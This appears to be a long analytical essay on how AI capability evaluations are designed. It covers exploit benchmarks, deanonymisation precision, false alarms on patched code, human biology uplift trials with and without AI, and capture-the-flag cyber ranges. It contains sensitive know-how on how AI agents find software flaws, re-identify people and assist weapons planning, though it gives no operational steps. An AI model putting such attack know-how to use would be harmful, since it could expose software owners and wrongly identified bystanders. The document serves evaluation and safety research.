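An answer key can hide ability even when the agent knows which flaw to use. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known vulnerabilities, each with a description and an input that triggers it. For each one, the agent had to build a working attack and retrieve a secret string, or flag, that it could reach only by running code without permission. A second AI agent then read the record of the attack to decide whether the attack had used the intended flaw. Of the two agents tried as judges, the better one agreed with people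 on all 58 cases that people had also judged.

With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and received credit for 157. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and received credit for 120. Mythos therefore leads by 31% in credited successes but only 8% in flags captured.

In most of the uncredited attacks, the agent noticed a more powerful flaw near the intended one while studying the code, and used it. More rarely, the agent decided that the supplied flaw was unusable and looked for a completely new way in. A test that names the flaw can therefore still reveal an ability to find others, although its main score doesn't measure that ability.

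The researchers have reasonable grounds for their rule. Older software often contains several flaws, some of which the model may already know about, so requiring one particular flaw makes comparisons between agents fairer. The rule also suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular bug is. But an attacker who gets in doesn't care which flaw made it possible. For a capability threshold, the number of flags captured seems more relevant, if the evaluator checks how many came from attacks that were already public. The *ExploitGym* paper reports both figures, and other benchmarks should too.

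Liu and colleagues have a similar rule for their web tasks. Their grader first confirms that an attack worked, then checks that it hit a page in the answer key. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that lets an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to. It received no credit for this in the main score, and the researchers noticed the flaw only because they reviewed by hand the reports that weren't in the answer key.

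### Unknown flaws among the failures

The first CyberGym experiments produced the same kind of discovery by accident. Agents wrote 759 inputs that crashed the patched program, whether or not they also crashed the vulnerable one, and all of these counted as failures under the benchmark's rule. The CyberGym team ran them on the latest versions of the software, where 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, the team had nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. Other crashes revealed 18 cases where the developers' original fix was incomplete.

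They then ran a deliberate search on the current versions of 431 projects, giving the agents only the code. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven unknown flaws. GPT-5 caused 56, which yielded 22. Four flaws appeared on both lists, so the search found 25 in all and brought the total to 34. (An earlier version of the paper, *CyberGym* (2025), counted 35 unknown flaws and 17 incomplete fixes.)

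Nobody knows how many flaws those 431 projects contain, so these counts don't give a success rate. But they show that GPT-4.1, which found the listed flaw only 3.5% of the time at level 0, could find flaws that years of automated testing had missed.

The CyberGym paper also argues that its benchmark is a good guide to this ability, because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 both at level 1 and in the open search. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for that. The ExploitGym and CyberGym-E2E results suggest that the ranking of models can change, or the gap between them can shrink, when the grader accepts only one particular flaw.

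## When the right answer may be absent

Most of the tests so far contained at least one right answer, but a real attacker often searches where there is none. The person who wrote an anonymous post may not be among the suspects, or the code may not contain the kind of flaw the model is searching for.

Accuracy can drop when the true author may be absent, even with a short list of candidates. Miralles-González and colleagues tested authorship methods on English fan fiction. When the true author was always among the candidates, their best method was right 89.0% of the time. When the author might be missing and the method had to detect this, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. The accuracy of an older method, STAR, fell from 76.1% to 59.4%. Both methods still ranked the true author about as highly as before when that author was present, so the extra errors came mostly from deciding whether to name anyone.

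### The precision formula

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision depends on the matchable fraction π. It uses three rates: recall, which they call the true positive rate (TPR); the false match rate (FMR), the share of queries with a match that get a wrong answer; and the FPIR, here the share of queries without a match that the system answers anyway.

Out of Q queries, πQ have a match. The system answers πQ × TPR of them correctly and πQ × FMR wrongly. It also gives (1 − π)Q × FPIR wrong answers to the queries without a match. Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers, and Q cancels:

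precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

The table shows what a hypothetical system with a TPR of 0.5, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.02 would do with a million queries.

| π | Right answers | Wrong answers, match existed | Wrong answers, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 500 | 19,800 | 20% |
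| 0.001 | 500 | 50 | 19,980 | 2.4% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 5 | 19,998 | 0.25% |

In every row, the same system finds half of the people who can be found. But its answers go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, because the number of right answers falls toward zero while false alarms stay at around 20,000.

The attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold, but the improvement has to be large. Rearranging the formula for a precision of 90% gives the highest FPIR the attacker can afford:

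FPIR = π ÷ (1 − π) × (TPR ÷ 9 − FMR)

If one query in 100 had a match, and the TPR and FMR stayed the same, the system could name someone for at most about one in 18,000 of the queries that have no match. If matches were ten times rarer, that limit would be about ten times lower.

### Tests in which everyone can be found

Many published results include no FPIR because every query had a match. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), a study of location traces, reports that an agent identified 72% of the cases in which an unambiguous identification was possible. This figure is recall, and it doesn't measure how often the agent would name somebody for the remaining traces. An attacker who bought a file of location data wouldn't know which traces could be identified unambiguously.

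Filtering answers by the model's own confidence can seem to solve the problem. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked models to identify the subjects of 822 synthetic interviews, each based on a real person with a public web page. A model could suggest several names per interview. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were right. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the model had marked as high confidence, precision rose to between 89% and 97%.

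This is good evidence that the models can recognise their weaker guesses when the right person can be found, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when the person has no web page. Suppose an agent confidently identifies 40% of the people who can be found and confidently names a stranger for just 2% of those who can't. If one interviewee in 20 can be found, about half of the agent's confident names will be wrong, and any mistakes about findable people would raise that share.

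Turning off web search may be the closest the study comes to testing a person who has left no trace online. Without search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gave high confidence ratings less often, and the names they gave those ratings stayed over 93% accurate. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did not make this adjustment, and the precision of the names it rated "very high" fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker therefore can't assume that a confidence rating that is reliable in one setting will be reliable in another.

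Wen and Li also searched for the subjects of all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, and verified 43 matches. Nobody knows how many of the other subjects could have been found, so π is unknown there too. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) partly remedies this for tests with a fixed pool by reporting how often the pool misses the true person. An evaluator still has to measure what the attacker does in those cases.

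### The claim about one match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues ran one experiment with unmatchable queries, using Reddit accounts split by date and a pool of 10,000 candidates. Of the query accounts, 5,000 had their other half in the pool and 5,000 did not. They estimated the three rates from these queries and used the formula to calculate recall at fixed precision for many values of π.

They report that their attacks reach at least 9% recall at 90% precision even when only one query in 10,000 has a match. From this they conjecture that such attacks still work "in hard real-world settings". If that is right, someone could run the attack on a million accounts, nearly all of which have no match, and trust the few names it returned.

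The result covers search alone, and search followed by a model that picks the best of 15 candidates. It doesn't cover their strongest system, because that system's tournament stage compares queries with one another and the rates can't be estimated separately. The model that picks from the 15 candidates is instructed to say which one "(if any)" matches, but it must output a candidate's number. It can't decline, so the system can abstain only by applying a threshold to a score.

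The sample is too small to show whether the system would reach 90% precision at π = 0.0001. With a recall of 9% and no false matches, that precision requires an FPIR of about one in a million. In a run of a million queries, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision would allow only one false alarm among the other 999,900. The experiment had 5,000 unmatchable queries. A single false alarm among them would have meant a measured FPIR of 0.02% and a precision of about 4%.

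The published figure is therefore possible only if none of the 5,000 passed the threshold. Lermen and colleagues don't state the number of false alarms, so this is calculated from their formula and sample sizes.

The false alarm rate can be above zero even when a test produces no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After n queries with no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. For 5,000 queries the limit is 0.06%, or 600 times the rate that the claim requires.

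Another reason to doubt a rate near zero is that an evaluator measuring recall at a given precision picks the threshold that achieves that precision on the test queries. Here, that threshold would be just above the score of the highest-scoring unmatchable query. A new unmatchable query has a 1 in 5,001 chance of scoring higher than all 5,000 old ones, because each of the 5,001 is equally likely to score highest. So the best single guess for the FPIR is about 0.02%.

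This table shows the precision that goes with 9% recall under each assumption, ignoring false matches:

| π | No false alarms ever | FPIR of 0.02% | FPIR of 0.06% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 31% | 13% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 4.3% | 1.5% |

The same reasoning explains why recall stops falling at about 9%. Once π is below about 2%, even one false alarm among the 5,000 would push precision under 90%. The threshold then has to exclude all 5,000, and it stays in the same place for every smaller π, so the same data would give about 9% recall even at one match in a billion.

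In the paper's appendix, Lermen and colleagues ranked queries by the similarity score of their best candidate, to see whether those with a true match would rank highest. The ranking was barely better than random, which makes the 9% recall more puzzling. That recall means roughly 450 correct matches scored higher than every unmatchable query, which is hard to reconcile with a near-random ranking unless the score separated matchable from unmatchable queries much better at the very top than elsewhere.

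Taken at face value, though, those 450 matches are a considerable achievement. By the rule of three, they support the claim of 90% precision down to a π of about 6%. That would cover an attacker with good reason to think that many of the targets are in the pool. Lermen and colleagues warn that the estimates vary a lot when π is small. Supporting the claim at a π of one in 10,000 would require about three million unmatchable queries with no false alarms.

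### Searching for people who may not be there

The attacker did much worse in a test on real data. EU law requires Google to share anonymised search records with rival search engines. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find named people in six months of these records from six countries. They collected public details about people such as conference speakers, then looked for matching searches, such as those of someone who visited the right city and logged in to the right employer's website. They didn't know whether any particular person was in the data. They used Google's Gemini models for much of the matching.

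The team claimed to have found 1,972 of 98,501 people. Google checked the claims against its account records and confirmed 93. It rejected 1,118 and could not confirm or reject the other 761, in many cases because the user had not been signed in. Precision was 5.7% by the team's main method of counting and between 4.7% and 7.7% by others.

Human review helped, but only 11.3% of the Gemini suggestions that a team member checked before submission were right, compared with 5.2% of those submitted without that check. The reviewers rated their confidence in about 58 of their matches as 4 or 5 out of 5. Google confirmed only 16 of all the reviewed matches, so it confirmed at most about 28% of the high-confidence ones.

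d'Entremont and colleagues calculate that each confirmed match took three hours and €105 of labour, and they say such a low cost would not deter an attacker. But an attacker wouldn't have Google's account records. For each correct name the attacker would hold about 20 others that were wrong or unconfirmed, with no reliable way to tell them apart.

A real attacker might also do better than the team, which had no internet access or coding assistant inside the secure environment. A rival search engine would also have its own logs to compare. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and checked the matches but did not help choose or carry out the attacks. The study can't separate the FMR from the FPIR because it doesn't count how many of the 98,501 people had searches in the data.

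d'Entremont and colleagues also describe an earlier test on UK census results, in which 40 of 81 claims were right. Most of those claims concerned the testers' own family and friends. They knew much more about these people, and could also be fairly sure that a census included them.

### Code that is already fixed

In software, evaluators can easily make a query with no right answer by using a patched control, in which they show the model the same code after the developers have repaired it. After Fort published his tests of small models on the FreeBSD flaw, a reader pointed out that one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, still reported a vulnerability in the repaired function. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times on each version.

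All six models found the flaw in every run on the unpatched code. On the patched code, they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in all three runs, Codestral 2508 in two and Qwen3 32B in one. The most common argument was that an attacker could bypass the new check by supplying a negative length, which is impossible because the variable can't hold negative numbers.

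If a model found every real flaw but also flagged two thirds of safe functions, then in a program where one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, it would give 666 false reports for every correct one. This ratio probably exaggerates the problem, because a recently patched function looks far more suspicious than ordinary code, and Fort thinks his prompt may have made the models more likely to report a flaw.

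Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs, but three clean runs on the patched code are very little evidence. An exact calculation puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 63%. The model also failed another of Fort's tests, on a short piece of Java code that looks open to attack but discards the user's input before it can do harm. GPT-OSS-120b called this code critically vulnerable, while GPT-OSS-20b correctly called it safe. A model's false alarm rate on one piece of safe code is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

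### Comparing reports before and after the fix

Priyanshu and colleagues' VLoc Bench tests whether models can find flaws by searching whole repositories. Each of its 500 tasks has a patched control, in which the model receives the repaired repository with the same instructions and description of a weakness class, and should report no files. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was the best model at finding the flaws, but it correctly reported no files for only 27.9% of the repaired repositories, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5 Nano.

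GPT-5 Nano found almost nothing even when the flaws were there, with a File F1 of 0.024, so its result on the repaired code doesn't show that it is better at recognising safe code. The small model Granite-4.0-1B got a perfect score on the repaired code and zero on the vulnerable code. Such results are easy to get because the scoring counts a refusal, a technical error or running out of commands as a correct "no vulnerability" response.

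A better measure is how much a model's behaviour changes when the flaw is fixed. The table compares how often some of the models reported any file before and after the fix. The first column comes from the paper's breakdown of failures and the second from its results on repaired code.

| Model | Reported a file before the fix | Reported a file after the fix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71% | 42% | −29 |
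| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 72% or 81% | −12 or −3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 67% | −6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Antares-3B | 98% | 97% | −1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 26% | +2 |

(GPT-5.5 has two figures because the breakdown of failures doesn't specify its reasoning setting. The lower one is for the highest setting.)

GLM-5.2 is the only model here that reported anything much less often after the flaw was fixed. Antares-3B, which is almost as good as GPT-5.5 at naming the right files, reports something nearly every time, whether or not the flaw is there. If half of a set of repositories contain the listed flaw, a report from GLM-5.2 would raise the probability that a particular repository contains it from 50% to 63%, while a report from Antares-3B would leave it at 50%. Antares-3B's reports are therefore almost no help in judging whether the flaw is present, though they may still be useful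 for deciding where to look first.

These comparisons may be too harsh, because a repaired repository can contain other real flaws. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't distinguish new discoveries from false alarms. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a case in Apache InLong, a data-processing system. Its developers fixed a missing permission check in 2023, but a closely related operation with the same fault stayed vulnerable for more than three years. On a test like VLoc Bench, a model would lose credit for correctly reporting the second fault in the repaired code.

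An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking a narrower question. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a second model reads the report on the patched code and checks whether the report still includes the specific flaw that the developers fixed. A report of a different flaw passes this check, but it passes even if that flaw is invented, so the evaluator learns only whether the model detected the repair.

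### What a false alarm costs

Whether low precision stops an attacker depends mostly on how easily the attacker can check an answer. If each check costs c, the average cost of checking per correct answer is c divided by precision. At a precision of 0.25%, that is $40 if each check is automatic and costs ten cents, and $40,000 if each check takes an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

Many suspected software flaws are easy to check. If a model flags a possible memory error, it can write an input that should trigger the error and run the program. A crash confirms the flaw, and hundreds of wrong guesses waste only some computing time. Fort describes Anthropic's own search as working this way, with a crash detector sorting the model's guesses. A high false alarm rate on patched code is therefore weak evidence that a model would be of little use to an attacker.

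The check doesn't work in every case. The missing permission check in InLong would not crash the program, and confirming a flaw like that requires setting up the system and showing that someone can do something they shouldn't be allowed to do. A model may also correctly identify a memory error but fail to write an input that triggers it.

The same mistakes often harm defenders more, because people can send them unchecked reports. Fort warns that a model that keeps reporting flaws already fixed would overwhelm maintainers with noise, and says such noise ended the bug bounty programme of the software project curl.

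Identifying a person has no built-in check like the crash that confirms a software bug. In the search-data test, only Google could check the names. When researchers identified scientists from Anthropic's interviews, they had to judge the matches themselves. Some attackers could test a name by contacting the person, and a scammer might not care whether it was right. But someone who wants to punish an anonymous poster may act on the best match without checking it.

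The person harmed by that error is a bystander. d'Entremont and colleagues note that incorrect claims of identification can cause harm, as correct ones can. The mistake may also never be discovered, since the real author has good reason to stay silent. At the upper limit of the FPIR in the Reddit experiment, an attack on a million accounts with 100 true matches would correctly identify nine people and wrongly name about 600.

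## Human trials of biology uplift and their fixed tasks

In the tests described so far, the model worked alone. Biology thresholds mostly concern what people could do with a model's help, such as whether a novice could do something dangerous. Uplift trials test this directly by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone.

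In the standard design, researchers recruit participants and assign them at random to two groups. One group can use AI models as well as the internet, and the other has only the internet. Both attempt the same tasks, and the people who judge the results don't know who had AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also running the AI alone, to check whether the people added anything to its answers. They measure uplift as a ratio:

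U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, U is 2. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues say such a result deserves the highest level of scrutiny. An infinite U can easily occur by chance in a small trial, for example if one of ten people succeeds with AI and none of ten succeeds without it.

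### The candidate set in a trial without answer options

A trial in which people write plans or do laboratory work can still be a closed-world evaluation, because the designers choose the task, know that it can be done and decide which results count as success. A real attacker has to choose a project first and may choose one that is far too hard.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning trial run by Amazon. The paper lists choosing the weapon and the target among the stages of an attack, but the trial's designers supplied both, along with a budget. After seeing a sample plan, participants planned the remaining stages on a form that guided them through each one.

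*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more open trial, which the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. But the designers chose the goals, stocked the laboratory and set the pass marks. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered one pass mark to a fifth of its original level because the materials they had supplied made the original too demanding.

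### Large gains on computer-based tasks

The largest measured gains come from tasks that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computer task, either with or without AI.

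The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so U is roughly 3.4. That is still a large effect, though ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general, and some participants had experience testing language models.

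The exception was a long virology task, on which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. The designers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped most with finding it. That is plausible, but the designers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

### Planning trials

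Planning trials ask participants to write a plan for all or part of an attack, which is then assessed by experts or with a scoring guide. The early trials were small. Gupta and colleagues list a RAND trial of 2023 models with 15 teams, which found no significant effect, and an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild effect. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. In 2025 it reported a U of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with only eight to ten people in each condition and no significance test.

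Averages from such groups can be fragile. In a newer trial, Beam's developer asked 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, ten with Beam and ten with another model, Kimi K3. The scoring guide listed 14 things that a workable plan should contain. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one outlier strongly affected the comparison.

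The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift in the usual sense, but most participants scored zero even with AI, so AI can't have helped most of them much on this task. The trial provides weaker evidence about the rest. Three of the 20 participants scored above zero, and a sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 3% and 38%. For a rare but very harmful act, those few people may matter more than the median participant.

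The Amazon trial was much larger, with 527 participants across four types of weapon, about 139 of them in biology. One group planned for a day with AI and another without it. A third planned without AI, then revised the same plans with AI on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which condition had produced them. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, although the experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as reflecting expert-level instruction. A model can therefore give expert-level help without making plans much better than people could write with a search engine.

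The strict rule for declaring uplift required the same measure to improve in both comparisons by at least a tenth of its scale, and to stay statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues argue instead for putting the avoidance of missed dangers ahead of the avoidance of false alarms, because missing a real danger does more harm. They also warn that such corrections can hide real risks.

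The design could also have overstated AI's benefit, because nobody revised a plan without AI. Any improvement on the second day could have come from the four extra hours of work alone. That makes the absence of uplift in biology a little more convincing.

Expert scores for the AI-assisted biology plans are uncertain, and nobody can carry out the plans to check them. The scientific reviewers gave the plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, while reviewers who specialise in terrorism and security gave them 25%.

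### The trial at the bench

Active Site's trial avoided that problem by having people do the work. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

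The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. U, the ratio of these rates, is therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

AI seemed more useful in parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, all but the final step of molecular cloning.

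Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated U for a typical task of this kind at 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. The designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

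The trial is still good evidence against a fivefold uplift for these novices, tasks and models, because five is well above the upper limit of 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be designed to detect. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. However, the trial provides little evidence about whether U was 1 or 2.

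### How large the gap is

The table compares some results from the two 2026 trials of novices:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | U | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based tasks overall (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | about 17% | about 3.4 | about +12 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +23 |
| Designing DNA fragments on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61 |
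| Virology task with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 | −5 |
| Cell culture at the bench (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13 |
| All three core tasks at the bench | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1 |

The size of the gap depends on the measure. U is much higher for the computer-based tasks than for cell culture, but in percentage points the cell culture gain is about as large as the average gain on the computer-based tasks. Since 55.3% of people managed cell culture without AI, U could not have gone above 1.8 for that task even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The contrast is clearer for the three core tasks together, where the success rate without AI was about as low as on the computer-based tasks and AI produced no visible gain.

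The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies. That is fair, since the people, tasks and scoring all differed. But the pattern also appears among professionals. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

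### What could explain it

Novices' gains with AI may partly reflect tasks that reward recognising an answer, since five of the eight task sets showed answer options. But novices with AI made their largest gain on the fragment-design task, which had no options, so answer options can't be the whole explanation. Few people did that task, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The age of the models also cannot explain the gap between the two trials, since both used much the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But it does limit how well the bench result applies to current models. The evaluation group METR (2026), in a post by one of the people who ran the bench trial, notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

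The evidence that hands-on skill explains the result is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill.

The cloning task also weakens the case on closer inspection. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and assemble them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the notebooks and chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only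 29 people had used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the 12 successes give a success rate of 41% for the hands-on work, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But choosing fragments is computer work, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift.

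Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that hands-on knowledge is a much weaker barrier than safety assessments assume. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who made an explosive. The case shows that such work is possible, but not how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is a different skill from growing cells.

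People may also fail to get the best answers a model can give. On one test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. In the lab, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, but people who were struggling may have asked more questions, so this doesn't show that heavier use was no help.

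The weak bench result therefore seems to be due partly to wrong advice and poor use of the models, and partly to the difficulty of hands-on work. The trial can't show how much each contributed, and so few participants finished that it could have missed a real benefit.

### What a fixed task adds and leaves out

Fixing the task removes the choice of project from the trial, which usually makes uplift look larger in percentage points. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing a feasible project from 10% to 20%, but only one person in five would choose a feasible project. When the choice of project is included, the chance of success rises from 2% to 4%. U is still 2, but the gain is two percentage points instead of ten.

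The effect on U depends on whether AI also helps people choose well. If it doubled the share of people who chose well, success would rise from 2% to 8% and the true U would be 4. If it led people towards impressive but unworkable projects and halved that share, success would stay at 2%, so the trial would have reported uplift when there was none.

Nobody has measured this effect in a human trial, but there is some evidence about how well AI agents make such choices alone. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench) gave agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This suggests that stating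 a goal can spare a model some of the work. However, the answer key was the laboratory's actual decision, so an equally good alternative might have scored badly.

Active Site's trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say their results don't show that novices could do all of this without more expertise or resources.

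Other restrictions make uplift look smaller. Someone who got stuck on molecular cloning couldn't switch to an easier way of reaching the same goal, because only the prescribed result counted. Participants also couldn't ask other people for help, study the tasks at home or use AI models from other companies. They had at most 156 hours. Since the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step, a longer trial might have turned that lead into more completed tasks, though the internet group would have had time to catch up.

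Better tools could also replace some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model wrote programs for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequences in three experiments. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their own result as a worst-case estimate or as a guide to what people could do with automated equipment.

The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of task. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more advanced training, arguing that they could already plan an attack without AI, so testing them would tell a developer little about whom a model newly enables. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a well-equipped group. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a trained team's from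 40% to 50%, the novice would have the higher U (3 versus 1.25), but the team would gain ten percentage points and the novice two. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

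## Agent tasks with a known solution or a fixed list of targets

The designers of the uplift trials chose projects they knew were feasible. Designers of tests for AI agents usually do the same, and an agent can often infer this from the form of the task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, somebody has planted a weakness in the machine that holds the flag. Unlike someone attacking a real system, an agent that recognises the exercise knows that there is a way in, which machine to attack, and that it has succeeded once it holds the flag.

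Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that evaluators often adapt these exercises from human competitions. Competitors have to be able to finish, so the agent can also infer that the solution probably takes hours rather than months, and that an odd detail in the set-up is probably there for a reason.

### Knowing when to stop

Knowing that a solution exists changes how long it makes sense to search. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability p that a network has a way in, and each day of work would find an existing one with probability q. After n days without success, the probability that there is a way in falls to

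p(1 − q)^n ÷ (p(1 − q)^n + 1 − p)

If p is 1, as in a capture-the-flag exercise, the result is 1 no matter how large n is. Failure then means only that the agent hasn't found the way in yet. The table shows what happens when q is 10% and the attacker starts with even odds.

| Days without success | Chance that a way in exists | Chance of finding it the next day | The same, if a way in is guaranteed |
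|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |

If a day's work costs $20 and a way in is worth $1,000, searching is worthwhile only while the chance of finding one the next day is above 2%. An attacker with even odds that a network has a way in should give up after 14 days, and will by then have found 77% of the ways in that exist. An attacker who is guaranteed that a way in exists should never give up and will eventually find them all. A success takes an average of 10 days, or $200, with the guarantee and about 28 days, or $563, without it, because some of the work goes into networks that have no way in. If only one network in ten had a way in, an attacker without the guarantee shouldn't start.

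Real agents don't calculate like this, and most tests stop them at a spending or time limit anyway. A model may also treat a task as solvable without being told that it is, since nearly every exercise it has encountered probably was. The guarantee matters most for long searches, where an agent that is unsure a solution exists has the most reason to quit.

### Simulated networks with a planted route

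A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Attacking one is a larger task than solving a single puzzle because the attacker has to get from one machine to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs a range called The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a small, weakly defended company network and reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026.

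*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version completed it in six of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts.

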